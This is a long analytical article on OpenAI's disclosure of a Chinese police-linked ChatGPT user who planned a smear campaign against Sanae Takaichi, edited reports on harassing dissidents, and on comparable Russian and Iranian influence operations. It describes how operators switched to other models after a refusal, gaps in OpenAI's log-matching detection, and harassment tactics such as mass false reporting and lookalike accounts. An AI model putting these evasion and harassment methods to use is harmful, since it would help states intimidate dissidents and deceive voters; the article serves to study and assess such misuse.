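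- **Privacy:** they may not monitor or profile people, or distribute their private information, without authorisation.
- **Politics:** the policies forbid political campaigning and foreign election interference.

OpenAI's ban on deception fits the Takaichi plan better than its ban on political campaigning does. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that explains the rule as it now stands, defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. It allows campaign workers to use ChatGPT for internal memos, briefings and planning documents. It forbids fake comments, fake letters from voters and other astroturfing, which means disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion. OpenAI therefore does not object to political planning as such. The problem with the Takaichi plan was that it proposed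 to deceive the public with fake people.

Using ChatGPT for police work did not in itself break OpenAI's rules in 2025. That year's policies required OpenAI's approval for "national security or intelligence purposes", but that clause did not mention law enforcement. A covert campaign against foreign politicians and exiled critics could count as intelligence work, depending on how one reads the phrase. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, also require approval for law enforcement purposes. Under the new wording, a police officer would need approval to have ChatGPT tidy up even a harmless work report.

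OpenAI's case study does not name the rule behind the ban. The attempt to plan the Takaichi campaign was probably enough to justify it. Editing the reports also looks like a violation, because they helped to run a harassment operation, even if no victim ever saw them.

### Why refuse the plan but edit the report?

OpenAI doesn't explain why ChatGPT refused only one of the two requests if both broke its rules. Part of the reason is that the usage policies cover what customers may do, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the models should respond. The version of 27 October came out between the two requests, so it can't have governed the earlier one, which ChatGPT refused. It is still the best available guide to what the company wanted ChatGPT to do, although OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it.

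The refusal fits the model's rules, which say it should refuse to help when a user shows illicit intent. That ban covers "improvements to user-provided plans", which is close to what this user wanted. A separate rule forbids advice or content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. One of its examples is a request for ways to turn Indian voters against their government. The Takaichi plan had a similar aim and openly included fake accounts.

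Whether a model should help depends heavily on what the user reveals. In another example from the document, the model should refuse someone who wants help building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume so that they can buy enough explosives. It should do the same calculation for someone who merely asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size, because that request doesn't state a harmful purpose. Like the person building the bomb, the user who wanted to discredit Takaichi stated their purpose in the request.

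The *Model Spec* is more permissive about editing. It allows the model to translate, summarise, reformat or correct the grammar of text that the user supplies, even when the model should not produce such content itself. For example, the model may extract names and phone numbers from a directory of former students that a user uploads, although it should not look up private numbers on request. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a text gains little ability to do harm from a tidier copy, and that many simpler tools can check spelling or translate. This reasoning applies fairly well to the editing of the status reports.

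But the exception doesn't clearly cover the Takaichi report. It applies to restricted or sensitive content, such as private information, and leaves the other rules in force, including the ban on helping with illicit behaviour. The report described a campaign that was still running, and a model that understood this could reasonably have concluded that polishing the report would help the people running the campaign. A human editor who recognised the campaign would probably have declined the job. ChatGPT may not have recognised it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the user made both requests in the same conversation or how openly the report described the operation as covert.

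A rule strict enough to block the police author would often block journalists too, because ChatGPT can't check who is asking. A journalist might obtain a leaked police report on the harassment of dissidents and ask ChatGPT to translate it or make a rough translation readable. That text could be almost identical to the one the police author pasted in.

OpenAI had already described this difficulty in its October 2025 report. A meaningful share of the threat activity it saw fell into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, so it looks at patterns of behaviour over time. Someone who edits one report about online harassment might be a researcher, but a user who edits them regularly, writes as a member of the teams and has asked for help with a smear campaign probably isn't. The *Model Spec* also leaves much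 of this misuse to measures outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity, because the model often lacks the context to judge. In this case OpenAI eventually acted on the account as a whole, but only after ChatGPT had been editing the reports for some time.

### What the refusal achieved

The refusal kept ChatGPT's advice out of the plan but did not stop the campaign. Operators had accounts in place by 27 October, less than two weeks after the user's request, so any delay was short. The refusal may not have delayed them at all, since they would have needed some time to open accounts and make memes even with ChatGPT's help.

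The operators may have turned to another AI model. Moving to another tool or account after a refusal or a ban is called displacement. CyberScoop says the group likely prepared the campaign with another model, and Axios reports that OpenAI thinks it probably went ahead with locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI's written case study concludes only that the operation appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The operators may not have needed a replacement, because the user already had six elements for the campaign, each with a clear theme and some with methods, and experienced propaganda staff could have worked out the rest in a meeting.

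ChatGPT might have improved the campaign if it had agreed to help. It writes good Japanese and would probably have caught the awkward hashtag that operators were still using in November, or the Chinese title above the Japanese meme. It could also have suggested arguments that suited Japanese voters better. But it could not have supplied established accounts with real followers or stopped the platforms from removing new ones, so even a better plan would have reached the public through the same easily removed accounts. By the user's own count, the operation lost almost 200 of them to platform removals within days, and no comparable loss can be traced to ChatGPT's refusal.

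The refusal didn't make the user noticeably more careful. They came back to ChatGPT with a progress report on the campaign it had declined to help plan. The hashtag in that report led investigators to the memes, the YouTube channel and the X account with the older insults against Li Ying. If OpenAI had closed the account on the day of the refusal, it would have known about the plan but probably couldn't have connected it with anything online. Nothing suggests that OpenAI left the account open on purpose.

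## How sure can we be that ChatGPT's part was small?

ChatGPT's part in the campaign was probably small, but almost all the evidence for this comes from OpenAI, and nobody has measured what share of the network's content came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI writes that the content it identified on the internet "did not appear to have been generated using our models". That statement covers only the posts, memes and websites its investigators found, and it leaves open what produced them. A person with an ordinary image editor could have made many of the memes.

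In CNN's broader version, Lyngaas wrote that other tools generated "much of the network's content", although OpenAI saw only part of the network. "Other tools" also suggests that software produced content that people may have written themselves. Lyngaas may have heard more at the press briefing, but OpenAI has not published the share of content that came from any tool.

### Where press accounts depart from OpenAI's

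Lyngaas, citing OpenAI, compared ChatGPT to a diary, but the company's case study describes periodic status reports. A status report may be less trustworthy than a diary nobody else reads, because its writer usually wants to impress a boss.

Some outlets departed further from OpenAI's wording. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026) repeated the diary comparison but dropped CNN's "much", which makes it sound as if other tools produced everything. It also said the ChatGPT user had personally created a dissident's fake obituary, but according to OpenAI, the user attributed the obituary to the operation's staff.

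"Official" also goes beyond OpenAI's wording, which could describe a contractor. CyberScoop went further and wrote that a law enforcement agency had uploaded the reports. An agency adopting ChatGPT is very different from one person using it, perhaps without permission. It is realistic that the user was a contractor, because in June 2026 OpenAI concluded that the people behind another group of banned accounts probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

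News reports also changed the details of the request about Sanae Takaichi. Jiji Press reported that the user had asked ChatGPT to post and spread negative comments, whereas OpenAI describes a request for help with a plan that included such comments. The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media* reported that the user had planned the campaign with ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had refused. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* overstated the effect of the refusal, saying the user "was forced to abandon their efforts", when OpenAI writes only that the user paused their requests. Savov's article for Bloomberg was closer to OpenAI's account, using the phrase "individual associated with" and presenting the scale of the campaign as OpenAI's interpretation.

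### How OpenAI compares its logs with public posts

OpenAI's logs contain what users typed or pasted in and what the model answered. Investigators can search the internet for the model's wording to see whether anybody published it. To see whether a user knew about a real operation, they can also search for names, phrases and events the user mentioned.

Investigators succeeded in finding ChatGPT's wording online in other cases that OpenAI published on the same day. In one, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. In another, about a campaign in Argentina, they found an article almost identical to ChatGPT's version, with the em dashes removed.

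OpenAI reports no match between the posts it found and ChatGPT's output for the police-linked user. This is the best evidence that ChatGPT did not write those posts, but matching would work less well if somebody had translated or heavily rewritten the text before posting it. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it compared the posts with only this user's logs or with everyone's, or how it checked the images.

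The three clearest links between the user and real operations came from searching for what the user had mentioned.

The user called the site with dissidents' personal information a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same Chinese phrase is the logo of revealscum[.]com, which OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. The phrase is so odd that the match is probably not a coincidence. But OpenAI doesn't say when the user wrote the prompt. If it was after May 2024, the user could have read about the site and claimed someone else's work.

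The website is also a reason for caution about ChatGPT's role. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Spamouflage operators had used its models to debug code for managing websites, including this one, and matching the models' output to public posts would not reveal that kind of help.

The user described how operators had tried to harass the dissident Jie Lijian by pretending that he had died, posting a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone in large numbers. In October 2023, the Chinese service of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that claims of his death had spread on the Chinese internet that August, with mass-produced obituaries, memorial photographs and gravestones. OpenAI also found an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary on 24 August 2023.

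Voice of America reported the hoax more than two years before OpenAI's disclosure, so its article is independent evidence that the hoax took place. The article doesn't show who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledges it cannot attribute the X account to a specific operation. As with the website, the user could have learned of the hoax from public sources.

The strongest link is the X account that insulted Li Ying and Safeguard Defenders in January 2025 and used the "right-wing symbiont" hashtag against Takaichi in November. The user had told ChatGPT about the harassment of Li and the group, and had mentioned the hashtag at the end of October, when it had barely begun to appear.

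The account's January memes attacked the group's staff by name. One portrayed the research director, Dinah Gardner, as a spy in front of a screen labelled "classified documents". Another combined a press photo of the founder, Peter Dahlin, with an image of the killing of George Floyd.

This link is harder to explain away than the other two, because very few outsiders could have known about such a new and obscure hashtag. Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, provides some independent support. It found that Spamouflage impersonated Safeguard Defenders in January 2025 to spread calls for the overthrow of Spain's government after deadly floods in Valencia. The account's insults came the same month, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the same people were behind both.

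All three links depend on OpenAI's description of the prompts, which outsiders can't inspect. If the description is accurate, the user knew about real operations and had inside knowledge of at least one. But the user could have known all this whether ChatGPT wrote every post or none, so the links don't show how large its role was.

### What OpenAI could have missed

OpenAI has linked only one ChatGPT account to the network, and that account's user said the network had 300 operators in a single province. The user's colleagues could have used ChatGPT from accounts that investigators never connected with this one. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two other groups of likely Chinese users who had ChatGPT write social media posts. One group also asked it for insults against Li Ying, and the other used terms typical of China's public security system. OpenAI doesn't link either group to the user it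 banned earlier and could not establish which institution the second group belonged to.

This objection would be weaker if OpenAI had searched its logs broadly. If it compared the posts with every user's output, it could have recognised a colleague's text without knowing who the colleague was. If it checked only the banned account, it could have missed that text.

The posts that investigators found are also a poor sample of the network's work. Even if they had checked 100 posts picked at random and found none written by ChatGPT, they could only be about 95% confident that its share of all the posts was below 3%. With a share of 3% or more, about 95 of every 100 such samples would include at least one ChatGPT post. The user claimed that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and 3% of 50,000 is 1,500.

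We can't make even that estimate from the real search. OpenAI doesn't say how many posts it checked, and it found them by looking for particular names and hashtags. Many of the posts came from the Takaichi campaign, which ChatGPT had refused to help plan, so they were less likely than most to contain its work. Others dated from 2023, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it still had the logs needed to check them.

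Investigators also can't see what operators do with rival companies' models or with models on their own computers. Nimmo told reporters in October 2025 that when operators combine several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use a specific one, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). He was discussing an earlier report, but the same limit applies to the Chinese case. OpenAI can check whether its own models wrote a particular post, but it can't work out ChatGPT's share of all the AI work without knowing how much the other models did.

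ChatGPT can also contribute to content that another model produces. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. The finished videos would not match anything in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI describes nothing similar in the police-linked user's requests, though a colleague with a separate account could have made such requests.

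### Motives to mislead

The user had a motive to impress superiors, so there is good reason to doubt the claims about staff, posts and successes, but inflating those figures would not hide heavy use of ChatGPT. If the network was half as large as the user claimed, ChatGPT's editing would be a slightly bigger part of the work, but still a minor one.

Perhaps more importantly, someone working for the Chinese police might not want to tell superiors that colleagues relied on an American service that isn't officially available in China. DeepSeek and Qwen would be safer to mention. The status reports are therefore weak evidence that nobody else in the network used ChatGPT, even if everything in them about Chinese models is true.

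OpenAI has reasons to present ChatGPT favourably. In a company newsletter for readers interested in Washington policy, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, emphasised that the model had refused and that the campaign seemed to have continued "without our tool". A story about Chinese police turning to Chinese models also suits a company that promotes its products as "democratic AI".

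Outside researchers used to check what companies said about influence operations. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that social media companies often gave researchers data on the fake accounts they had removed. Her former team at the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and account removals between 2019 and 2024. The researchers' evidence supported some of the companies' descriptions of networks but not others. DiResta was writing about Chinese accounts that posted on American AI policy, a subject on which she thinks OpenAI and X have "skin in the game". OpenAI also has a stake when it assesses the role of its own product.

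OpenAI has repeatedly reported heavier uses of ChatGPT, which is the best reply to the suspicion that it played down this one. In June 2025 it disclosed that Chinese propagandists had used the chatbot to write posts and comments, as well as performance reviews for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). It has since described several Russian and Chinese operations that published ChatGPT's text. Only OpenAI could see the logs, so it would hardly have disclosed these cases if it were determined to hide ChatGPT's role. This record makes it unlikely that OpenAI lied about the police-linked user, but it could still have missed accounts.

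### What outsiders have confirmed

No outside researcher appears to have tested how much of the network's content came from ChatGPT. A proper test would require OpenAI's logs, because nobody can reliably identify the model behind a short post from its wording alone. The available outside evidence is about whether such campaigns exist and whom they target.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security think tank, found a network of more than 330 fake accounts active between December 2025 and February 2026. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes the network as very likely Chinese. X's location feature showed that several accounts were based in Hong Kong or connected through an Android app for China, and activity peaked during Chinese business hours. One part of the network portrayed Takaichi as corrupt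 and militaristic. That part had 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld.

FDD's findings make a Chinese campaign against Takaichi more believable, but they probably don't describe the same set of accounts. FDD's observations begin in December, after OpenAI's searches. They focus on corruption and an alleged link to a cult, while the status report focuses on immigration, the cost of living, the far right and tariffs. FDD doesn't mention AI tools or the ChatGPT user.

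Fulde-Hardy (2026), in *Save the Date for Spamouflage*, reports that the operation spread altered flyers for a Safeguard Defenders event in June and July 2026, probably to disrupt it. This means Spamouflage kept targeting the group after OpenAI's disclosure. Her findings add support for the user's claims about the network's targets, but they don't show how much ChatGPT was involved.

Japanese officials took the threat seriously without confirming OpenAI's account. A spokesperson for Takaichi told Reuters that her office knew of suspicious foreign accounts that had posted about Japan's elections. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the situation threatened the foundations of democracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026). Neither official gave evidence about who ran the accounts or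 which AI models the operators used.

The *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the disclosure as confirmation of what Li Ying and others have experienced for years. Dissidents' testimony supports the claim that a campaign exists, and they may know about threats that never appeared in public. But someone who receives an insult usually can't tell whether a person, ChatGPT or another model wrote it.

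### What is firm, likely and unknown

We can be sure that the hoax about Jie Lijian took place and that somebody used the obscure hashtag against Takaichi. We can be nearly as sure that the user had inside knowledge of the campaign against her, provided OpenAI described the prompts accurately, and there is no good reason to think it didn't.

ChatGPT probably wrote none of the posts that OpenAI found, and this user probably got little from it beyond editing. The network as a whole probably also made little use of ChatGPT, though that is less certain. The user's references to local models and the lack of matching text suggest light use, but a few colleagues with separate accounts could have used it more heavily without OpenAI noticing.

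Nobody outside the network knows how many of its operators had ChatGPT accounts, how much of the content came from AI, or which models produced it.

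## How far did the network's work reach, and what limited it?

Almost nobody saw the posts against Takaichi that OpenAI found. On 28 November 2025, a month after the YouTube channel opened, none of its videos of her had more than four views. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically had no likes, replies or shares, and OpenAI thinks many of the posts never reached a genuine audience. Some of the views could have come from operators checking their own uploads.

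Posts from the accounts that platforms had already removed may have drawn a little more attention than the surviving ones, because posts that attract attention probably also attract complaints. But they can't have been up for long, since the user said platforms removed the accounts in the first few days.

Engagement with the wider operation was not much better, by the user's own figures. Of the more than 50,000 posts that the user's unit claimed to have made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

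Even this small number may overstate the unit's reach. The user wrote of thousands of accounts, and a few hundred of them could have left 300 comments on a colleague's post without any outsiders. But if outsiders wrote most of the comments, the unit had some real successes. If the total was just under 150, those posts alone would have drawn roughly 45,000 shares and comments. OpenAI doesn't say what the posts were about or where they appeared, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

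### The Breakout Scale

Investigators rarely know what an operation's managers wanted to achieve, which makes success hard to measure. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed a way round this in 2020, when he worked at Graphika. His scale has six categories, based mainly on how far an operation's content spreads:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads through one community on several platforms, or through several communities on one platform.
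3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. The operation triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

By these definitions, the Takaichi campaign would reach Category Two at most, because its posts appeared on several platforms but there is no sign that they spread among real people. OpenAI did not rate the Chinese case or explain why, though it rated the three other influence operations it disclosed that day, two at the low end of Category Four and one at the top of Category Three. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) had put the older Chinese network in Category Two and noted that only the company's own investigators had viewed some of its posts.

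The Breakout Scale works well for propaganda but can miss successful intimidation. A campaign to turn Japanese voters against their prime minister has to reach many of them, and anyone can check whether its posts have spread. Analysts can use the scale "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted", according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*. For intimidation, those changes are the main thing to measure. If a dissident stops posting after reading one private threat, the threat has worked, but an analyst who looks only at how content spreads will find nothing.

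Category Six covers part of this gap. If false complaints led a platform to restrict a dissident's account, that would arguably be a concrete action. The network would then belong in Category Two for its posts and Category Six for its complaints, which would make it hard to compare with other networks.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, similarly argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that need posts to go viral but fits poorly where wide exposure isn't necessary. The paper cites Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, which in 2025 found fake personas promoting political narratives for paying clients and called for new ways to assess operations that build relationships. The paper's framework adds conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and information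 inherent to AI models. These additions would help assess fake personas that befriend people, but they don't obviously help assess threats against someone's parents.

### Is institutional capacity a better measure?

In OpenAI's newsletter, Baker conceded that engagement was limited but proposed judging the case by "institutional capacity" instead. By this she meant the provincial teams, hundreds of operators and thousands of coordinated accounts that seemed to be part of routine state security work.

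A network's capacity affects what it can do next. A team with salaries and monthly reports can replace 200 lost accounts with 200 new ones and pursue the same person for years, while a private troll would probably lose interest much sooner.

The network's staff and accounts show how much the state put in, but not whether any of the targeted dissidents gave up. Most of the evidence for the network's size also comes from status reports whose author had reason to exaggerate, and those reports suggest that a large staff attracted little attention. Fewer than 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts got over 300 shares or comments. That is fewer than one such post for every two operators if the unit was the province's whole team of 300, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it was, or how long the posts took.

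SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that digital influence can only be assessed rigorously by comparing how people behaved with how they would probably have behaved without the operation. Views, shares and networks are useful only as far as they help with that comparison. For the Chinese network, this means asking whether dissidents posted less, lost followers or cancelled protests because of its actions.

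According to the user's status reports, some dissidents had lost followers, others had become less active or given up entirely, and platforms had taken down some dissidents' accounts. OpenAI writes that these claims "should not be taken lightly", given the harassment the user described. It doesn't identify anyone who gave up, and people may stop posting for other reasons. The three X accounts it checked on 30 November, including those of Li Ying and Hui Bo, were still active.

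### The case of Hui Bo

OpenAI could partly check what the user said about Hui Bo's X account. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to Hui's tweets and provoked him into arguing back. They then filed thousands of reports that his replies violated X's standards, hoping its automated systems would downgrade his account. They also created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for him would find the fakes. The user claimed that X had restricted Hui's account as a result.

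On 29 November 2025, investigators found that X had put a warning page in front of Hui's profile. Visitors who clicked through reached the real account, which had a blue checkmark and 11,055 followers. A search for his name brought up many accounts with the same name and profile picture, and none of the top results was his. Some of the fakes displayed an email address and phone number that were not on Hui's profile, possibly to harass him further.

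Investigators could see both results that the user had described, the restriction on Hui's X account and the lookalike accounts, but not what had caused the restriction. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether anyone had sent the abusive reports, or how. X may have acted on complaints from unconnected users or on something Hui had written, and the user could have noticed the restriction and claimed credit for it. The lookalikes are stronger evidence of the network's work, because someone had to make them and there are few innocent reasons to copy one person's profile so many times. OpenAI doesn't say how long the restriction lasted or how many readers Hui lost because of it.

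Baker called such methods "the weaponization of platform governance". They suit a network without an audience, because people can file complaints without having followers. They also seem to have taken a lot of work. If operators did file thousands of reports, that was roughly one for every few followers Hui had.

A dissident also named Hui Bo described much worse treatment in The New York Times' *‘Orwellian Climate of Fear’* (2025). He is probably the same person, although the article doesn't mention his X account. He moved from China to Los Angeles in 2017 and later commissioned statues of President Xi Jinping and his wife kneeling with their hands bound. He planned to display the statues near a summit Xi was attending in San Francisco in November 2023. That October, he said, FBI agents warned him he was in great danger and recommended that he move.

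Federal prosecutors have charged two men with organising a harassment campaign to stop the protest. According to the newspaper, someone put tracking devices on Hui's car and slashed its tyres to keep him from driving the statues to San Francisco. Hui said Chinese police had also questioned his parents. Shortly before the summit his mother, who was in her 80s, phoned him in tears and begged him to stay away. He said he had no choice but to cancel his plan.

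This comes close to meeting SKEMA Publika's test. Hui had announced the protest on social media, so we know what he intended, and he says pressure made him cancel. He doesn't mention hostile posts among the reasons. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI connects the two accused men with the ChatGPT user's teams. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said he was unfamiliar with Hui's case and called the US allegations about silencing critics a smear.

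The pressure delayed Hui but did not silence him. He has since lost more than 30 pounds and has trouble sleeping, but he opened an exhibition of the statues in Corona, California, with security cameras at the doors. He reasoned that he would face huge risks whatever he did and said, "Therefore, I will continue."

### What other targets have said

In February 2024, two years before OpenAI's disclosure, Li Ying, who lives in Italy, wrote on X that police were checking his 1.6 million followers and the people in his comments "one by one". The Independent reported that he also shared private messages from followers, who claimed that police had interrogated people and that one person had lost their job.

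Li told anyone who was scared to unfollow him. By the next afternoon he had 1.4 million followers, at least 100,000 fewer than the day before, according to Bloomberg News' *China Protest Watcher Says Police Questioning His X Followers* (2024). *China*, by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, cites CNN's figure of some 200,000 lost within a few days. If that is right, about one in eight of his followers left.

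Judging by the timing, fear of the police and Li's own warning almost certainly caused the drop. In an interview republished by the American television station KEYT, a follower whom CNN called Lee said a police officer phoned him early one morning and summoned him to "have tea", a euphemism for questioning. At the police station, Lee didn't know whether he followed Li's account. He logged into X while the officer watched, found the account and unfollowed it.

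Fake accounts and hostile posts played no part in Lee's decision. The user may have been referring to this kind of loss when claiming that dissidents had lost followers, but OpenAI doesn't say which dissidents the reports were about.

The follower count probably understates the damage, because someone could keep following Li but stop sending him videos. His account publishes news and videos that other people send him, often from inside China, so he depends on people who are willing to take a risk. A May 2024 Safeguard Defenders investigation of the attempts to silence him, reproduced in China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium*, also describes a chilling effect on his followers.

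According to ARTICLE 19, the authorities also threatened to block Li's parents' pensions unless he deleted his account. In April 2023 he found that all his Chinese bank accounts had been frozen, and his parents told him about new surveillance cameras outside their home. ARTICLE 19 has also called on X to end a "shadow ban" on Li's account, which makes it harder to find without removing it. Such a ban might result from mass complaints or from something else.

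The *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* is weaker evidence of how the campaign affected Li. It has no named author and refers to "Teacher Li" in the third person, so its words can't be attributed to him. Its figures come from OpenAI's disclosure. It also presents the disclosure as confirmation that the Communist Party used AI for cyberattacks, although OpenAI could not confirm even that the teams had tried the local models.

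Hui and Li both continued their work, as did Chen Weiming, a sculptor in California. After vandals set one of his sculptures on fire in 2021, he rebuilt it in steel, and he told The New York Times that the attacks had deepened his resolve. But reporters can most easily interview people who still speak in public. Someone who closed an account to protect their parents has good reason not to tell a newspaper, so the published statements probably make the targets look more resilient than they were as a group.

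### What held the network back

The propaganda's main weakness was its lack of an audience. Most of the accounts used against Takaichi were only days or weeks old, and the platforms removed many before they could gain followers.

The six tweets that investigators found in the case of Rybar, the Russian network, suggest how much an account's following affects reach. ChatGPT wrote all six from one prompt, and each appeared on a different X account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

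OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than whether AI had written the tweets. In its data, the larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. Followers could explain much of the gap, but something else must have helped, perhaps the time of posting, shares by other large accounts or the wording.

If followers matter this much, better text would have done little for the campaign against Takaichi. A better title might have doubled the YouTube video's views, but only from four to eight. The operators needed accounts that people already followed, or influencers willing to share the material. The user said they had approached Japanese influencers, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any agreed to help.

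But six tweets are weak evidence for a general rule. OpenAI gives follower counts only for the accounts at the two extremes. Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, so the operators could have given the best one to the largest account. ChatGPT wrote all six, so we can't tell whether tweets written by people would have done better or worse on the same accounts. The large account may also have gained its followers through years of posts that people wanted to read, in which case good writing could matter a great deal over time.

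In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two Chinese groups that did use ChatGPT to write for social media. Most of the posts it traced to them got little or no visible engagement, and it put the activity in Category One. These groups failed to find an audience even with a better writing tool than the Takaichi campaign may have had.

Accounts with few followers can sometimes reach people through paid advertising. In one of the Cambodian scams that OpenAI disclosed alongside the Chinese case, the scammers used targeted social media advertisements to reach young men in Indonesia, and OpenAI thinks these were a key reason people responded. OpenAI doesn't mention any advertising by the police-linked network. Advertisements might have reached more Japanese voters, but they would also have left payment records and gone through the platforms' review.

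Follower counts matter much less for threats, since an account with no followers can still send its target an abusive reply or private message. Better text from ChatGPT would probably have added little to the threats, because most of the dissidents OpenAI names read Chinese, which the operators could write without help. The threats that changed people's behaviour relied on police power inside China. Hui had brought his wife and children to Los Angeles, but the police could still question his parents in China.

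## What have other state operations gained from chatbots?

Chatbots have mostly saved other operations time on paperwork and routine writing. They have also helped operators write fluently for foreign readers, and in one Iranian case this fluency probably helped fake journalists get articles into real publications. Operations that used chatbots to mass-produce social media posts have generally found few readers.

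OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, provides the most useful cases for comparison. A false front is a person or organisation that looks independent but is run by hidden operators. OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, which it called "Dark Clark" (from Russia) and "Bogus Bylines" (from Iran). The table compares them with other operations that OpenAI has rated on the Breakout Scale, where six is the highest category.

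| Operation and year of disclosure | Apparent origin | Main known use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (2026) | Russia | Reports to superiors | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines (2026) | Iran | Editing and pitching articles, writing comments | 4 |
| International Burke Institute (2026) | Russia | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| Stop News (2025) | Russia | Articles, posts and video scripts | 2 |
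| Nine—emdash Line (2025) | China | Social media posts | 2 |
| Data Center Bandwagon, Tech and Tariffs (2026) | China | Posts, images, work reports and code | 1 |
| STORM-2035 (2025) | Iran | Tweets | 1 |

The operations that relied most on ChatGPT for social media posts have the lowest ratings, but they also relied on fake accounts that few people followed, so the ratings don't show that AI-written text puts readers off. OpenAI found that campaigns to place false stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those built on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

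"State operation" is a loose label for some of these cases. OpenAI thought Stop News looked like the work of a marketing company and Bogus Bylines looked like a campaign for hire. It also has not tied Dark Clark to a particular government agency, although the people running that operation asked ChatGPT far more about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, than about any other Russian organisation.

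### Internal reports

The people behind Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to draft reports for their superiors, much as the user linked to Chinese police did. Some reports discussed pay scales, hiring and dismissals at the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). OpenAI concluded from these details that the operators probably ran the centre themselves.

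Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians were "trying to use AI to create a shortcut and do less work". He added that it helped get them caught.

Chinese operators had made the same mistake a year earlier. In a case OpenAI named "Sneer Review", they used ChatGPT to write a performance review that detailed how they had set up and run their operation, according to an NPR story that Michigan Public carried in June 2025.

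One of the two Chinese groups from June 2026 revealed even more about its methods. OpenAI called it "Data Center Bandwagon" because it blamed American data centres for rising electricity bills. Its work reports explained how to build believable Facebook personas from posts about daily life, combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed some. ChatGPT generated some of these reports as well as editing them, so it may have contributed ideas, but the group still found almost no audience.

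In all these cases the chatbot replaced a few hours of office work. There is no evidence that the reports made any of the operations more effective, and investigators could learn from them what the operators were doing.

A government office could gain more if the chatbot also collects the information. Anthropic found officials using its Claude models to automate daily intelligence reports and query government surveillance databases, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Researching and writing a report every day takes staff far more time than producing one every month, so automating it could save them considerable time. One Chinese state security bureau had written an internal manual on using AI in surveillance.

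### Forgeries and the Category Five rating

Dark Clark received its high rating because of a hoax in which ChatGPT had no clear role. The operators claimed they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine. These featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

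A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera. A response from a political figure lifts an operation to Category Five.

The school event and the politician's response are public, but the evidence for the impersonation comes from the operators themselves. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit elsewhere for events they did not cause. This claim is more believable than most, because a school in Peru would have little reason of its own to choose Bandera. But the operation targeted Latin America and the response came from Poland, so luck probably played a large part.

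ChatGPT's contribution to other forgeries is clearer. The operators used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. CyberScoop describes two fake recordings that the group spread:

- In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians.
- The other appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026. A supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial.

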